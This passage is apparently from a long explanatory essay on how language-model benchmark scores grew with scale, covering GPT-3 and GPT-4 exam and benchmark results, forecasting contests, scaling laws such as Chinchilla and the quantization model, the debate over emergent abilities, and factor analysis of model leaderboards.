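| GPT-4, before post-training | 86.4% | none |

Models have since passed the estimated expert score of 89.8% on MMLU. Epoch AI reports a score of 93% for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and counts MMLU among the benchmarks that models had saturated before GPT-5 came out later that year. The benchmark is now of little use for comparing leading models.

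UnifiedQA's result shows that the scores in the table do not depend on model size alone. It has 11 billion parameters, a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, but it had been trained to answer questions from other datasets and scored 5 points higher. A version with only 60 million parameters scored 29.3%, higher than the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

### The 2021 forecasting contest

Few people expected scores to rise as fast as they did. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MMLU, commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict what the best results on four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of them, MMLU and MATH, tested language models. MATH is a set of challenging high-school mathematics problems.

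The forecast for the best MMLU score in June 2022 was 57%, 11 points below the actual 68%. The forecast for MATH was much further off. According to *AI's bewildering rate of change*, a short post on a personal website, models solved around 5% of the problems in 2021 and the forecast for 2022 was 12.7%. The result was 50.3%. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted. He had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did, and he thought most of his colleagues would have made worse predictions than he had.

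The forecasters had given probability distributions as well as single numbers, and both results fell far out in the tails. Some of this overconfidence came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution could be. One forecaster, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's review of the contest, put the chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result at about 40%, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above the 95th percentile of their forecast.

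The same comment suggests a reason for the miss on MATH. As the forecaster remembered it, the only published results in 2021 came from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and from GPT-3 given a few examples. Neither used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its working before it answers, or self-consistency, in which the model produces several solutions and the most common answer is used. Better methods of getting answers out of a model can raise its score without making the model larger, and a forecaster who extrapolates from size alone will miss those gains.

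The other two benchmarks dealt with images and video. Progress on recognising actions in video was within the range that forecasters thought plausible, and progress on resisting deliberately altered images was slower than they expected. Only the two language benchmarks improved faster than expected. This would be expected if something common to both had improved, although two results are very weak evidence.

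Forecasts for the following year were mixed. Both results fell well inside Steinhardt's distributions. The Hypermind forecasters' range included the MATH result, but *AI forecasting two years in* reports that they missed again on MMLU, where the true score was far outside their range. Forecasts have improved since. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that in a later survey on five benchmarks related to AI research, the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate.

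### GPT-4 takes exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no figures for the model's size, training compute or data. Outsiders could see that scores had risen since GPT-3 but not how much the model had grown, so they could not cleanly compare scores by model size, as Brown and colleagues had done with eight sizes of GPT-3.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams designed for people, using past papers and commercial practice material. It did not train the model specifically for these exams. Where the pretraining text contained some of the questions, OpenAI scored the model with and without them and reported the lower score. The percentiles show how a human candidate with the same score would rank.

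| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT, law school admission | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| GRE, quantitative | 147 of 170 (about 25th) | 163 of 170 (about 80th) |
| GRE, writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 (0th–7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Language | 2 of 5 (14th–44th) | 2 of 5 (14th–44th) |
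| AMC 10, school mathematics contest | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |
| Codeforces, programming contests | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

(AP exams are taken by American high-school students for university credit.)

GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on 26 of the 34 exams and coding tests in OpenAI's full list, the same on seven and lower on one. Three of the ties were at the maximum score, which left no room for improvement. The other four, on the GRE essays, the two AP English exams and AP World History, were below the maximum. The gains covered subjects with little in common, such as biology and wine, but they were uneven enough that nobody could have predicted the English or Codeforces results from the bar exam score.

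The bar result attracted the most attention. Three months earlier, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) had reported that GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of the exam's multiple-choice questions correctly and had predicted that a language model would soon pass that part. GPT-4 did better than that on the whole exam, but a later reanalysis by Martínez lowered its percentile. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises the reanalysis, which compared the same performance with more representative groups of people. GPT-4 placed at the 68th percentile among those who take the exam in July and at the 45th among qualified attorneys. Compared with the attorneys on the written portions alone, it placed at the 15th.

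Martínez's objection does not change the rise from 213 to 298 points. It shows how much a percentile depends on the comparison group, and that one exam score can hide a large difference between how well a model picks the right answer and how well it writes a good one.

OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on conventional benchmarks. This table adds GPT-3's few-shot results for the datasets Brown and colleagues also used. The last column gives the best score from any system outside the report, including systems trained specifically for the benchmark.

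| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.3 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 |
| ARC Challenge | 51.5 | 85.2 | 96.3 | 86.5 |
| WinoGrande | 77.7 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 85.1 |
| DROP: reading with arithmetic, F1 | 36.5 | 64.1 | 80.9 | 88.4 |
| HumanEval: programming | – | 48.1 | 67.0 | 65.8 |
| GSM-8K: school arithmetic problems | – | 57.1 | 92.0 | 87.3 |

In 2020, GPT-3 trailed the best fine-tuned systems on most benchmarks. GPT-4 beat them on all of these benchmarks except DROP. GPT-3's scores are not strictly comparable with the later ones, because Brown and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, while OpenAI showed GPT-4 all the options and asked for a letter. A model that is shown the alternatives has more information, so some of the 34-point rise on ARC between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5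 may be due to the format.

The results in other languages are better evidence of breadth. OpenAI machine-translated MMLU into 26 languages, and GPT-4 scored higher in 24 of them than the best earlier models had in English. Those 24 included Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, which are much rarer than English on the web. GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned law and medicine separately in Welsh, so it could apparently use knowledge in one language that it had learned in another.

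### Before and after human feedback

After pretraining, OpenAI trained GPT-4 further on people's preferences between its replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the high exam scores came from this stage, they might reflect practice at answering questions the way people want. To check, OpenAI gave the model the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after this training.

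GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the exams' multiple-choice questions before post-training and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that the exam scores come mainly from pretraining. The comparison supports this for multiple-choice questions, but OpenAI couldn't compare essays fairly because the model is poor at following the instruction to write one before post-training.

Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. They rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. AP Chemistry rose by 13 points and AP Microeconomics fell by 13. Many of these exams are short, so a few questions can change a score considerably. The rise from 20% to 32% on the AMC 12, a harder version of the AMC 10, is a difference of three questions out of 25. These figures are not enough to tell whether human feedback left each ability unchanged or improved some and damaged others.

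Some of GPT-4's training was directed towards tests even before human feedback. OpenAI mixed part of the MATH and GSM-8K training sets into the pretraining text to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. These examples made up a tiny fraction of the total, and OpenAI verified that the GSM-8K test questions were not among them, but GPT-4 had still practised the kind of problem the benchmark contains. OpenAI advises readers to place GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM-8K somewhere between ordinary few-shot performance and the result of full training for the benchmark. The comparison with GPT-3.5's 57.1% is also flawed because GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, and the report lists no such prompting for GPT-3.5.

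OpenAI left BIG-bench out of GPT-4's results because portions of the benchmark had accidentally been included in the training data. It checked the other tests for contamination by taking three random 50-character strings from each question and searching for them in the training text. OpenAI acknowledges that this search would miss a slightly reworded copy.

### Code and instructions

GPT-3.5 was not simply a larger GPT-3 either. OpenAI released several models between GPT-3 and GPT-4, some with extra training on computer code and some with instruction tuning or human feedback. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) tested them all zero-shot. Three of its tasks show how differently they moved:

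| Model | SQuAD 1.1 | MNLI | Finding names in news text |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | 69.1 | 30.0 | 10.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 83.4 | 48.0 | 66.0 |
| text-davinci-001 | 86.2 | 43.5 | 20.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 89.0 | 45.5 | 55.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 78.2 | 63.7 | 51.8 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 65.7 | 67.9 | 44.8 |

The original GPT-3 scored worst or nearly worst on every task, but its successors ranked differently on different tasks. The code model was the best at finding names. From text-davinci-001 to gpt-3.5-turbo, scores on inference (MNLI) rose by 24 points while scores on questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) fell by 20, and across those four models the two correlate at −0.91. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, and gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI tuned for conversation, may have given good answers in full sentences that matched the short reference answers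 poorly. But even if the drop on SQuAD is partly an artefact of scoring, SQuAD scores no longer predicted scores on the other tasks. Scores did not diverge like this among the eight sizes of GPT-3.

Comparing developers gives a similar result. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, about level with the 70.7% of the best language model from outside OpenAI under few-shot testing. On the programming problems of HumanEval, GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% and the best outside language model 26.2%, probably because OpenAI had put more effort into training on code. Two developers could therefore produce models with similar general knowledge but very different programming ability, and a single score per model would hide that difference.

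Instruction tuning, however, seems to have raised scores fairly widely. Flan-PaLM scored 75.2% on MMLU, 4.5 points more than U-PaLM, which was also built from PaLM but was not instruction-tuned. Instruction tuning covers many tasks at once, so one might expect its benefits to spread further than those of training on a single task.

### The search for tasks that get worse with size

Larger models did better at nearly everything, so in 2022 a group led by Ian McKenzie launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which they did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the contest. Entrants submitted a dataset of text-completion questions, plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it, and an argument for why the task mattered. The organisers offered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. The contest had two rounds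 so that entrants could improve a task after seeing how other models did on it.

Eleven tasks won prizes. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a person was right to take a bet, given the odds and the outcome. In all the worked examples in the prompt, good bets won and bad bets lost. In the test question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins, so a model that has learned to judge by the outcome gets it wrong. Larger models had been more likely to make this mistake. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) concludes from the prize tasks that larger models can use their extra capacity for counterproductive shortcuts, such as relying on misleading signals or imitating undesirable patterns in text.

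Many of these trends soon reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven tasks, performance fell with model size at first and then rose again in still larger models. When the researchers put a single worked example in the prompt, none of the eleven kept getting worse with size. With written-out reasoning as well, performance on many of the tasks improved with size throughout. However, someone had to write these examples by hand for each task, which requires knowing in advance where the model goes wrong. OpenAI found that GPT-4 also reversed the decline on Hindsight Neglect.

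The contest could not establish how common such tasks are, because entrants searched for them and submitted the ones they found. It did show that larger models do worse on some tasks and that people can construct such tasks deliberately. The reversals also mean that a decline over several model sizes is poor evidence of how the next size up will score. The 2025 paper looks at the amount of reasoning a model does before answering, rather than its size, and presents tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy.

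## Why lower prediction error raised many scores at once

Apart from such exceptions, larger models did better on most tests, although pretraining had taught them only to predict the next token. The usual explanation is that more compute lowers the loss, a model with a lower loss gives right answers a higher probability, and higher probabilities lead to higher scores. Researchers have measured the effect of compute on loss over many orders of magnitude and found it very regular. The effect of loss on scores is less regular, and most disputes about sudden new abilities are about this effect.

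### From compute to loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When they picked the best model size for each compute budget, the loss followed a power law:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and the tokens. The exponent is small, so the loss falls slowly. Ten times more compute reduces it by about 11% (10^−0.050 ≈ 0.89), so a loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67. Because the loss is an average negative logarithm, e^−L is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next. In this example, that probability would rise from 5.0% to 6.9%, and two more tenfold increases in compute would bring it to 12%.

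Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last, but developers took several in quick succession. A chart by Kearns, based on data from Epoch AI, shows training compute growing tenfold every 1.2 years after the Transformer appeared in 2017, compared with every five years before. The shape of the network mattered much less. When Kaplan and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed and varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent.

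Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending extra compute mostly on size. For a tenfold budget, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and trained it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that parameters and tokens should grow equally, so by about 3.2 times each. They fitted the loss with the formula

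L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little training data.

Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and which developers lower gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models and read off losses partway through it, before the learning rate had come down. Those losses were too high, which biased their estimate towards larger models. Most of their models were also much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues. By the corrected estimate, a model the size of GPT-3 should be trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 was.

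To test the correction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's loss was about 4% lower. These are some of its scores:

| Benchmark | Gopher | Chinchilla | Change |
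|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: questions that invite common errors | 43.7 | 66.7 | +23.0 |
| BIG-bench, average of 62 tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 | +10.7 |
| RACE, high-school reading exams | 71.6 | 82.3 | +10.7 |
| MMLU | 60.0 | 67.6 | +7.6 |
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 74.5 | 77.4 | +2.9 |
| HellaSwag: choose the right continuation | 79.2 | 80.8 | +1.6 |
| PIQA: everyday physics | 81.8 | 81.8 | 0.0 |

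Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, and worse on only four of them and four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. In most earlier comparisons, the better model was also the larger one, so nobody could tell whether size or loss mattered more. Here the model with a quarter of the parameters did better almost everywhere, which suggests that loss mattered more. But this is only one pair of models, and they also differed in their tokens, their mixture of text and the algorithm that adjusted the parameters. The gains were also very uneven, as a 4% reduction in loss came with a gain of 23 points on one test and no gain on another.

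### One objective, many subjects

Kearns describes web text as the product of human thinking, such as political argument, mathematical reasoning and the recall of historical facts. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a page that contains "2534 + 7261 =". There are too many sums like this to memorise, so the efficient way to predict the next tokens is to add the numbers. Predicting one physicist's reply to another takes some physics. The GPT-2 results showed that other pages teach some translation. In all these cases, training uses the same rule and adjusts the same parameters.

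Benchmark questions resemble this text. An MMLU prompt looks much like a page of exam questions with an answer key, and a model that has learned to predict such pages puts more probability on the right letters. Only a tiny share of web text is about chemistry or law, but the average loss still reflects how well a model predicts it. This is because models soon exhaust what they can gain from easy tokens, such as those that only require spelling, and any further improvement has to come from harder predictions. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens for models of several sizes and found that values near zero were by far the most common but contributed little to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits, to which the model had given a probability of between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024.

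A lower average loss does not guarantee improvement in every subject. Kaplan and colleagues trained models only on pages that Reddit users had linked to, then measured their loss on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web. As the loss on the training text fell, the loss on each other kind of text fell by about the same amount. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers and court opinions. Chinchilla also did better than Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model from another developer, on every part except a set of mathematics problems and the chat logs of an Ubuntu forum. Improvement seems to be more even across subjects between models that share a recipe than between models from different developers.

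Some qualities do not improve as prediction error falls, because training rewards accurate prediction of whatever people wrote, including insults. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 unprompted passages each from Gopher and Chinchilla and rated their toxicity with an automatic classifier. The averages were 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla, a negligible difference.

### A formal account with separate skills

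This explanation does not require a general ability. Michaud and colleagues propose that a network learns a long list of separate pieces of knowledge and skill, which they call quanta. Each quantum is either learned or not. Some are useful far more often than others, and a well-trained network acquires them in order of usefulness. The frequency with which text calls for the k-th quantum follows a power law:

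p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

In the simplest version, predicting a token requires just one quantum. The average loss is b on tokens whose quantum the network lacks and a, which is lower, on tokens whose quantum it has. After the first n quanta, the expected loss is a plus (b − a) times the combined frequency of all the quanta still missing. The sum of p_k over all k greater than n shrinks approximately as n^−α, so

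L_n ≈ a + constant × n^−α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the gap between the loss and a shrinks as a power of model size. The loss curve is smooth because it combines the effects of thousands of quanta, each of which is either learned or not.

Michaud and colleagues first built artificial data that fit these assumptions. They defined 500 tasks, and in each one the network had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 bits was odd or even. The first task came up most often, and the frequencies of the others fell off as a power law. When the researchers enlarged the network or the training set, the overall loss fell smoothly. The loss on each individual task stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, generally earlier for the more common tasks.

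The results were less clear for real language. The researchers examined seven Pythia models, which had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the token embedding table) and had all trained on about 300 billion tokens of The Pile. The loss fell as N^−0.083 for the six smaller models, but the largest did not fit the curve. Loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that most tokens follow this pattern because they draw on many quanta. They acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they had only one training run for each size.

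They also looked for quanta in the smallest Pythia model. For 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently, they calculated how each parameter would have to change to improve the prediction, then grouped tokens for which these changes were similar. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which the model was continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicts that group size falls with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. They measured −1.24 and put the uncertainty of their method at 0.2 or more. This agreement is weak evidence for the theory, because they obtained similar curves from a toy version of the clustering process with enough noise.

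Suppose, under this model, that each question on a test needs one quantum. Test A has 100 questions, whose quanta are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from the 10th to the millionth, so each tenfold increase in n adds 20 points to the score. Test B also has 100 questions, but their quanta all lie between the 50,000th and the 60,000th. Models score zero on it until they have learned 50,000 quanta, and get full marks once they have learned 60,000. The average score over many tests like B, with different thresholds, rises as gradually as the score on test A. GPT-3's average score over 42 benchmarks could therefore rise smoothly even if its scores on many of the individual tests jumped.

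Scores would also correlate strongly if this model were true. A larger network would have every quantum a smaller one has, plus more, so it would do at least as well on every test, even if no two tests shared a quantum. The general factor would be n, the number of quanta learned. This resembles Thomson's sampling account of human intelligence, except that the tests don't need to overlap. The correlation would depend on all the networks learning from similar text, because the text determines the order of the list. Adding a lot of code to the training data would move programming skills up the list and leave history skills where they were or push them down.

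Researchers still use the model, though parts of it fit badly. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that it predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. For example, Kaplan and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.077 for parameters and 0.76 for steps, but the model implies about 0.07 for steps. The assumption that quanta are independent is also doubtful. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that language models tend to learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If skills build on one another, the mutualism account, in which abilities help each other grow, may be a better comparison than Thomson's. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the model to cases where developers run short of text and repeating it brings no new rare skills.

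### How steady improvement can look sudden

A scoring rule can also turn gradual progress into a jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Success per token | Tokens right, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
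| 0.50 | 5.0 of 10 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 of 10 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 of 10 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 of 10 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 of 10 | 0.90 |

The model improves a great deal from 0.50 to 0.80 while its score hardly moves, and then the score rises by 49 points from 0.80 to 0.95. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model had suddenly acquired an ability.

In 2022, many researchers thought that abilities appeared suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper collected examples from several model families. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. On MMLU, GPT-3,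 Gopher and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at around 10²² FLOP but much better at 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The paper also counted methods that help only large models as emergent. For example, writing out intermediate steps improved the answers of Google's LaMDA only above about 10²³ FLOP.

Their most instructive case is WiC, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Brown and colleagues had suggested that GPT-3 failed on it because it reads text in only one direction. Google's PaLM, which also reads in one direction, scored no better than chance at 62 billion parameters but above chance at 540 billion. Repeated chance-level scores had led capable researchers to suspect the design, but more scale was enough to beat chance.

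Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharpness and unpredictability came from the choice of metric. The same model outputs can show a jump when scored with a nonlinear or all-or-nothing metric and a smooth, predictable curve when scored with a linear or continuous one. When they rescored addition problems to give credit for partly correct answers, they found that larger models got progressively more of the digits right (Quanta Magazine, 2024). "With bigger models, you get better performance," Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, but he saw no evidence of anything beyond that.

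The argument is clearly right about long answers with exact scoring, but it explains some other cases less well. GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 11.9% with 6.7 billion parameters to 55.5% with 13 billion. The answers have at most three digits. If the model gets each digit right or wrong independently, its success rate per digit rose from about 0.49 to 0.82, which is less abrupt than the rise in the score but still hardly gradual.

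Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection and called it at best an incomplete explanation, because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, where a model gives only one letter and errors cannot compound. But multiple-choice scoring can hide progress too. A model that raises the probability of the right letter from 0.25 to 0.35 still gets no credit if it gives a wrong letter 0.40.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar benchmark in Chinese, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They scored models saved at different points in training by accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. Four equal probabilities give 0.75. In the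 example where the right letter has 0.35, one wrong letter has 0.40 and the other two have 0.125 each, the Brier score improves to 0.61 although accuracy is unchanged. If the jump came only from all-or-nothing scoring, the two continuous measures should have improved steadily. But all three measures stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then improved.

Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. An advantage of this definition is that a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly can count as equally advanced. The definition does not explain why an ability appears at a particular loss.

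Schaeffer and colleagues leave a similar gap. Even if a smooth measure exists for every task, somebody still has to explain why success per token starts to rise at a particular scale, and to predict when the score users care about will follow. The two can differ because a program with one wrong token in ten may not run at all. Wei and colleagues found that, on six BIG-bench tasks with sudden jumps, the loss on the correct answers had been falling while the scores were still near chance, but they could not use it to predict when the jumps would come.

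Some tasks may have a real threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval problem that a Transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, whichever metric is used. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another explanation for jumps in scores, which is that larger models become predictably better at using the examples in a prompt, and instruction tuning makes them better at following requests. A jump on an arithmetic test could then come from understanding the prompt better, without any new skill in arithmetic. Training on similar tasks can also move the point at which a jump appears.

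*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking a claim of emergence by using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompt, removing the worked examples, and looking inside the model for signs of progress before the jump. Few early claims had passed all these checks.

### Predicting scores in advance

If loss drives scores, researchers should be able to forecast a large model's results from those of smaller models. They have tried this both directly from compute and from loss.

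A score cannot fall far below guessing or rise above the maximum, so a straight line against compute must eventually fail. Owen (2024) fitted an S-shaped curve instead, as Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) explain in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. With the error rate E scaled between 0 and 1, the relation is

log(E/(1 − E)) ≈ α + β log C

with β negative when more compute reduces the error. Owen used public models from several developers. This provides more data but mixes models that get different results from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues replaced compute with a few numbers that they derived from each model's scores on standard benchmarks. Several tasks with supposedly sudden jumps then followed a smooth S-curve, and they could predict the upper part of it from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama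 2. Some of the jumps had appeared sudden because each family contains only three to five models, which leaves large gaps on the curve.

*Compression represents intelligence linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) is one of several papers that report a roughly linear relation between benchmark scores and some simple transformation of the loss. It relates scores to how well models compress text. A compression program can use a language model to store each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a model with a lower loss produces smaller files. Counting bits per character makes it possible to compare models that split text into different tokens.

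OpenAI made predictions of this kind before it finished training GPT-4. It fitted a power law with a constant term to the losses of smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. For coding, it used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's success rate on a subset of the HumanEval programming problems. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, a measure that keeps changing even while a model solves very few problems. Predicting the success rate in advance was a harder test than fitting a curve to existing results, but it covered only one benchmark, and OpenAI acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict.

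### Tasks that do not follow the curve

Successful forecasts may give too favourable a picture, because researchers tend to show the tasks on which a method works. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and examined all 46 of its tasks. They looked for a close fit to

y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the score and x is the model's prediction error on text outside its training data. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly in this way. On the other 28, scores fell as the models got better at prediction, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend. These were not obscure tests. They came from the same well-known benchmarks that researchers routinely use to compare models.

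Whether a model scores higher than its prediction error would suggest also depends on the text used to measure that error. Some of the models had trained on C4 and others on RedPajama, two large collections made mostly of web pages. When Lourie and colleagues measured the error on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to score higher at the same error on CoQA, the test of questions about documents. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to score higher, although the CoQA scores themselves had not changed.

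Lourie and colleagues also compared results on ten tasks used by both Gadre and colleagues and a second project, whose models had 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, one project's scores rose steadily as prediction improved, while the other's went up and down. The projects had used different prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's scores showed no trend, apparently because its models' losses were too similar to show one. Lourie and colleagues excluded another task because the testing software had marked wrong answers as right.

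Some of these irregularities probably come from poor measurement, as the BoolQ case suggests, and the 39% figure comes from a single project. Models this small may also be guessing on many tasks, as most of the GPT-3 models did on the hardest inference questions. The share of tasks that behave irregularly between GPT-3 and GPT-4 could therefore differ from 61%. Even so, a forecaster cannot assume a smooth curve for a new task without checking. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that choosing the metric carefully reduces the irregularity but does not remove it.

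The same paper cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that helps reconcile these results. They found that loss corresponds closely to performance across changes in model size, design and how text is split into tokens, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. The eight GPT-3 models were all trained on the same mixture of text. The training data usually differs between models from different developers, and it also differed between GPT-3 and the successors that OpenAI trained on additional code, which may be why scores diverged more in those comparisons.

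## 2023 to 2024: measuring the factor that benchmarks share

By 2023, public leaderboards listed results for many models from different developers on the same tests. HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University, covered dozens of models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covered thousands. Researchers could now use factor analysis, which psychologists apply to people's test scores, to work out how many numbers it takes to describe the models' results.

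### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test.

1. Standardise the scores. For each test, subtract the average over all models and divide by the standard deviation. Every test then has a variance of 1, so a test with widely spread scores counts no more than any other, and p tests have a total variance of p.
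2. Correlate every pair of tests. Twelve tests make 66 pairs.
3. Extract components. Find the weights, with squares that add up to 1, for which the weighted sum of a model's scores varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is its eigenvalue. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.
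4. Compare with random data. Fill tables of the same dimensions with random numbers, extract their components too, and keep only those real components whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones. Statisticians call this parallel analysis.

Suppose that all p tests correlate with one another at the same value r. The best weights are then equal, at 1/√p each, and the variance of the weighted sum is 1 + (p − 1)r. Dividing by the total variance gives the first component's share:

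(1 + (p − 1)r)/p

If every pair of tests in a set of twelve correlates at 0.73, the first eigenvalue is 9.03, and the first component explains about 75% of the variance. The other eleven components explain about 2% each. If the tests were uncorrelated, every component would explain about 8%. With many tests, the first component's share is close to the average correlation, so reporting that one component explains 75% of the variance is mostly another way of giving that average.

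The comparison with random data matters most for small samples. Random numbers for 591 models and 12 tests give a first eigenvalue of about 1.3, because some tests correlate by chance. For 29 models and 27 tests, it is about 3.5. An eigenvalue of 3 would therefore be strong evidence of a real pattern in the larger sample but no evidence of one in the smaller sample.

Principal components describe all the variance in the table, including whatever is peculiar to a single test. Factor analysis tries to describe only the variance that tests share. With one factor, it treats a model's standardised score on test i as

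xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ

where f is the model's position on the factor, λᵢ is the test's loading, and eᵢ is a part that no other test shares, such as the effect of an odd prompt. Two tests should then correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The method looks for loadings that reproduce the observed correlations. For twelve tests that all correlate at 0.73, the factor accounts for 73% of the variance, close to the 75% of the first component. The two methods differ more when tests are few and weakly related. With three tests that correlate at 0.3, the first component has 53% of the variance and the factor only 30%.

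Kearns points out that principal component analysis amounts to a factor model with no test-specific error. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran both methods on the same scores and compared the results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. For the 13 models with ratings, a model's average factor score correlated with its rating at 0.73, and its average component score at 0.28. Its average test score correlated more strongly than either, at about 0.86, so the comparison only weakly supports using factor analysis to rank models.

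### The strength of the general factor

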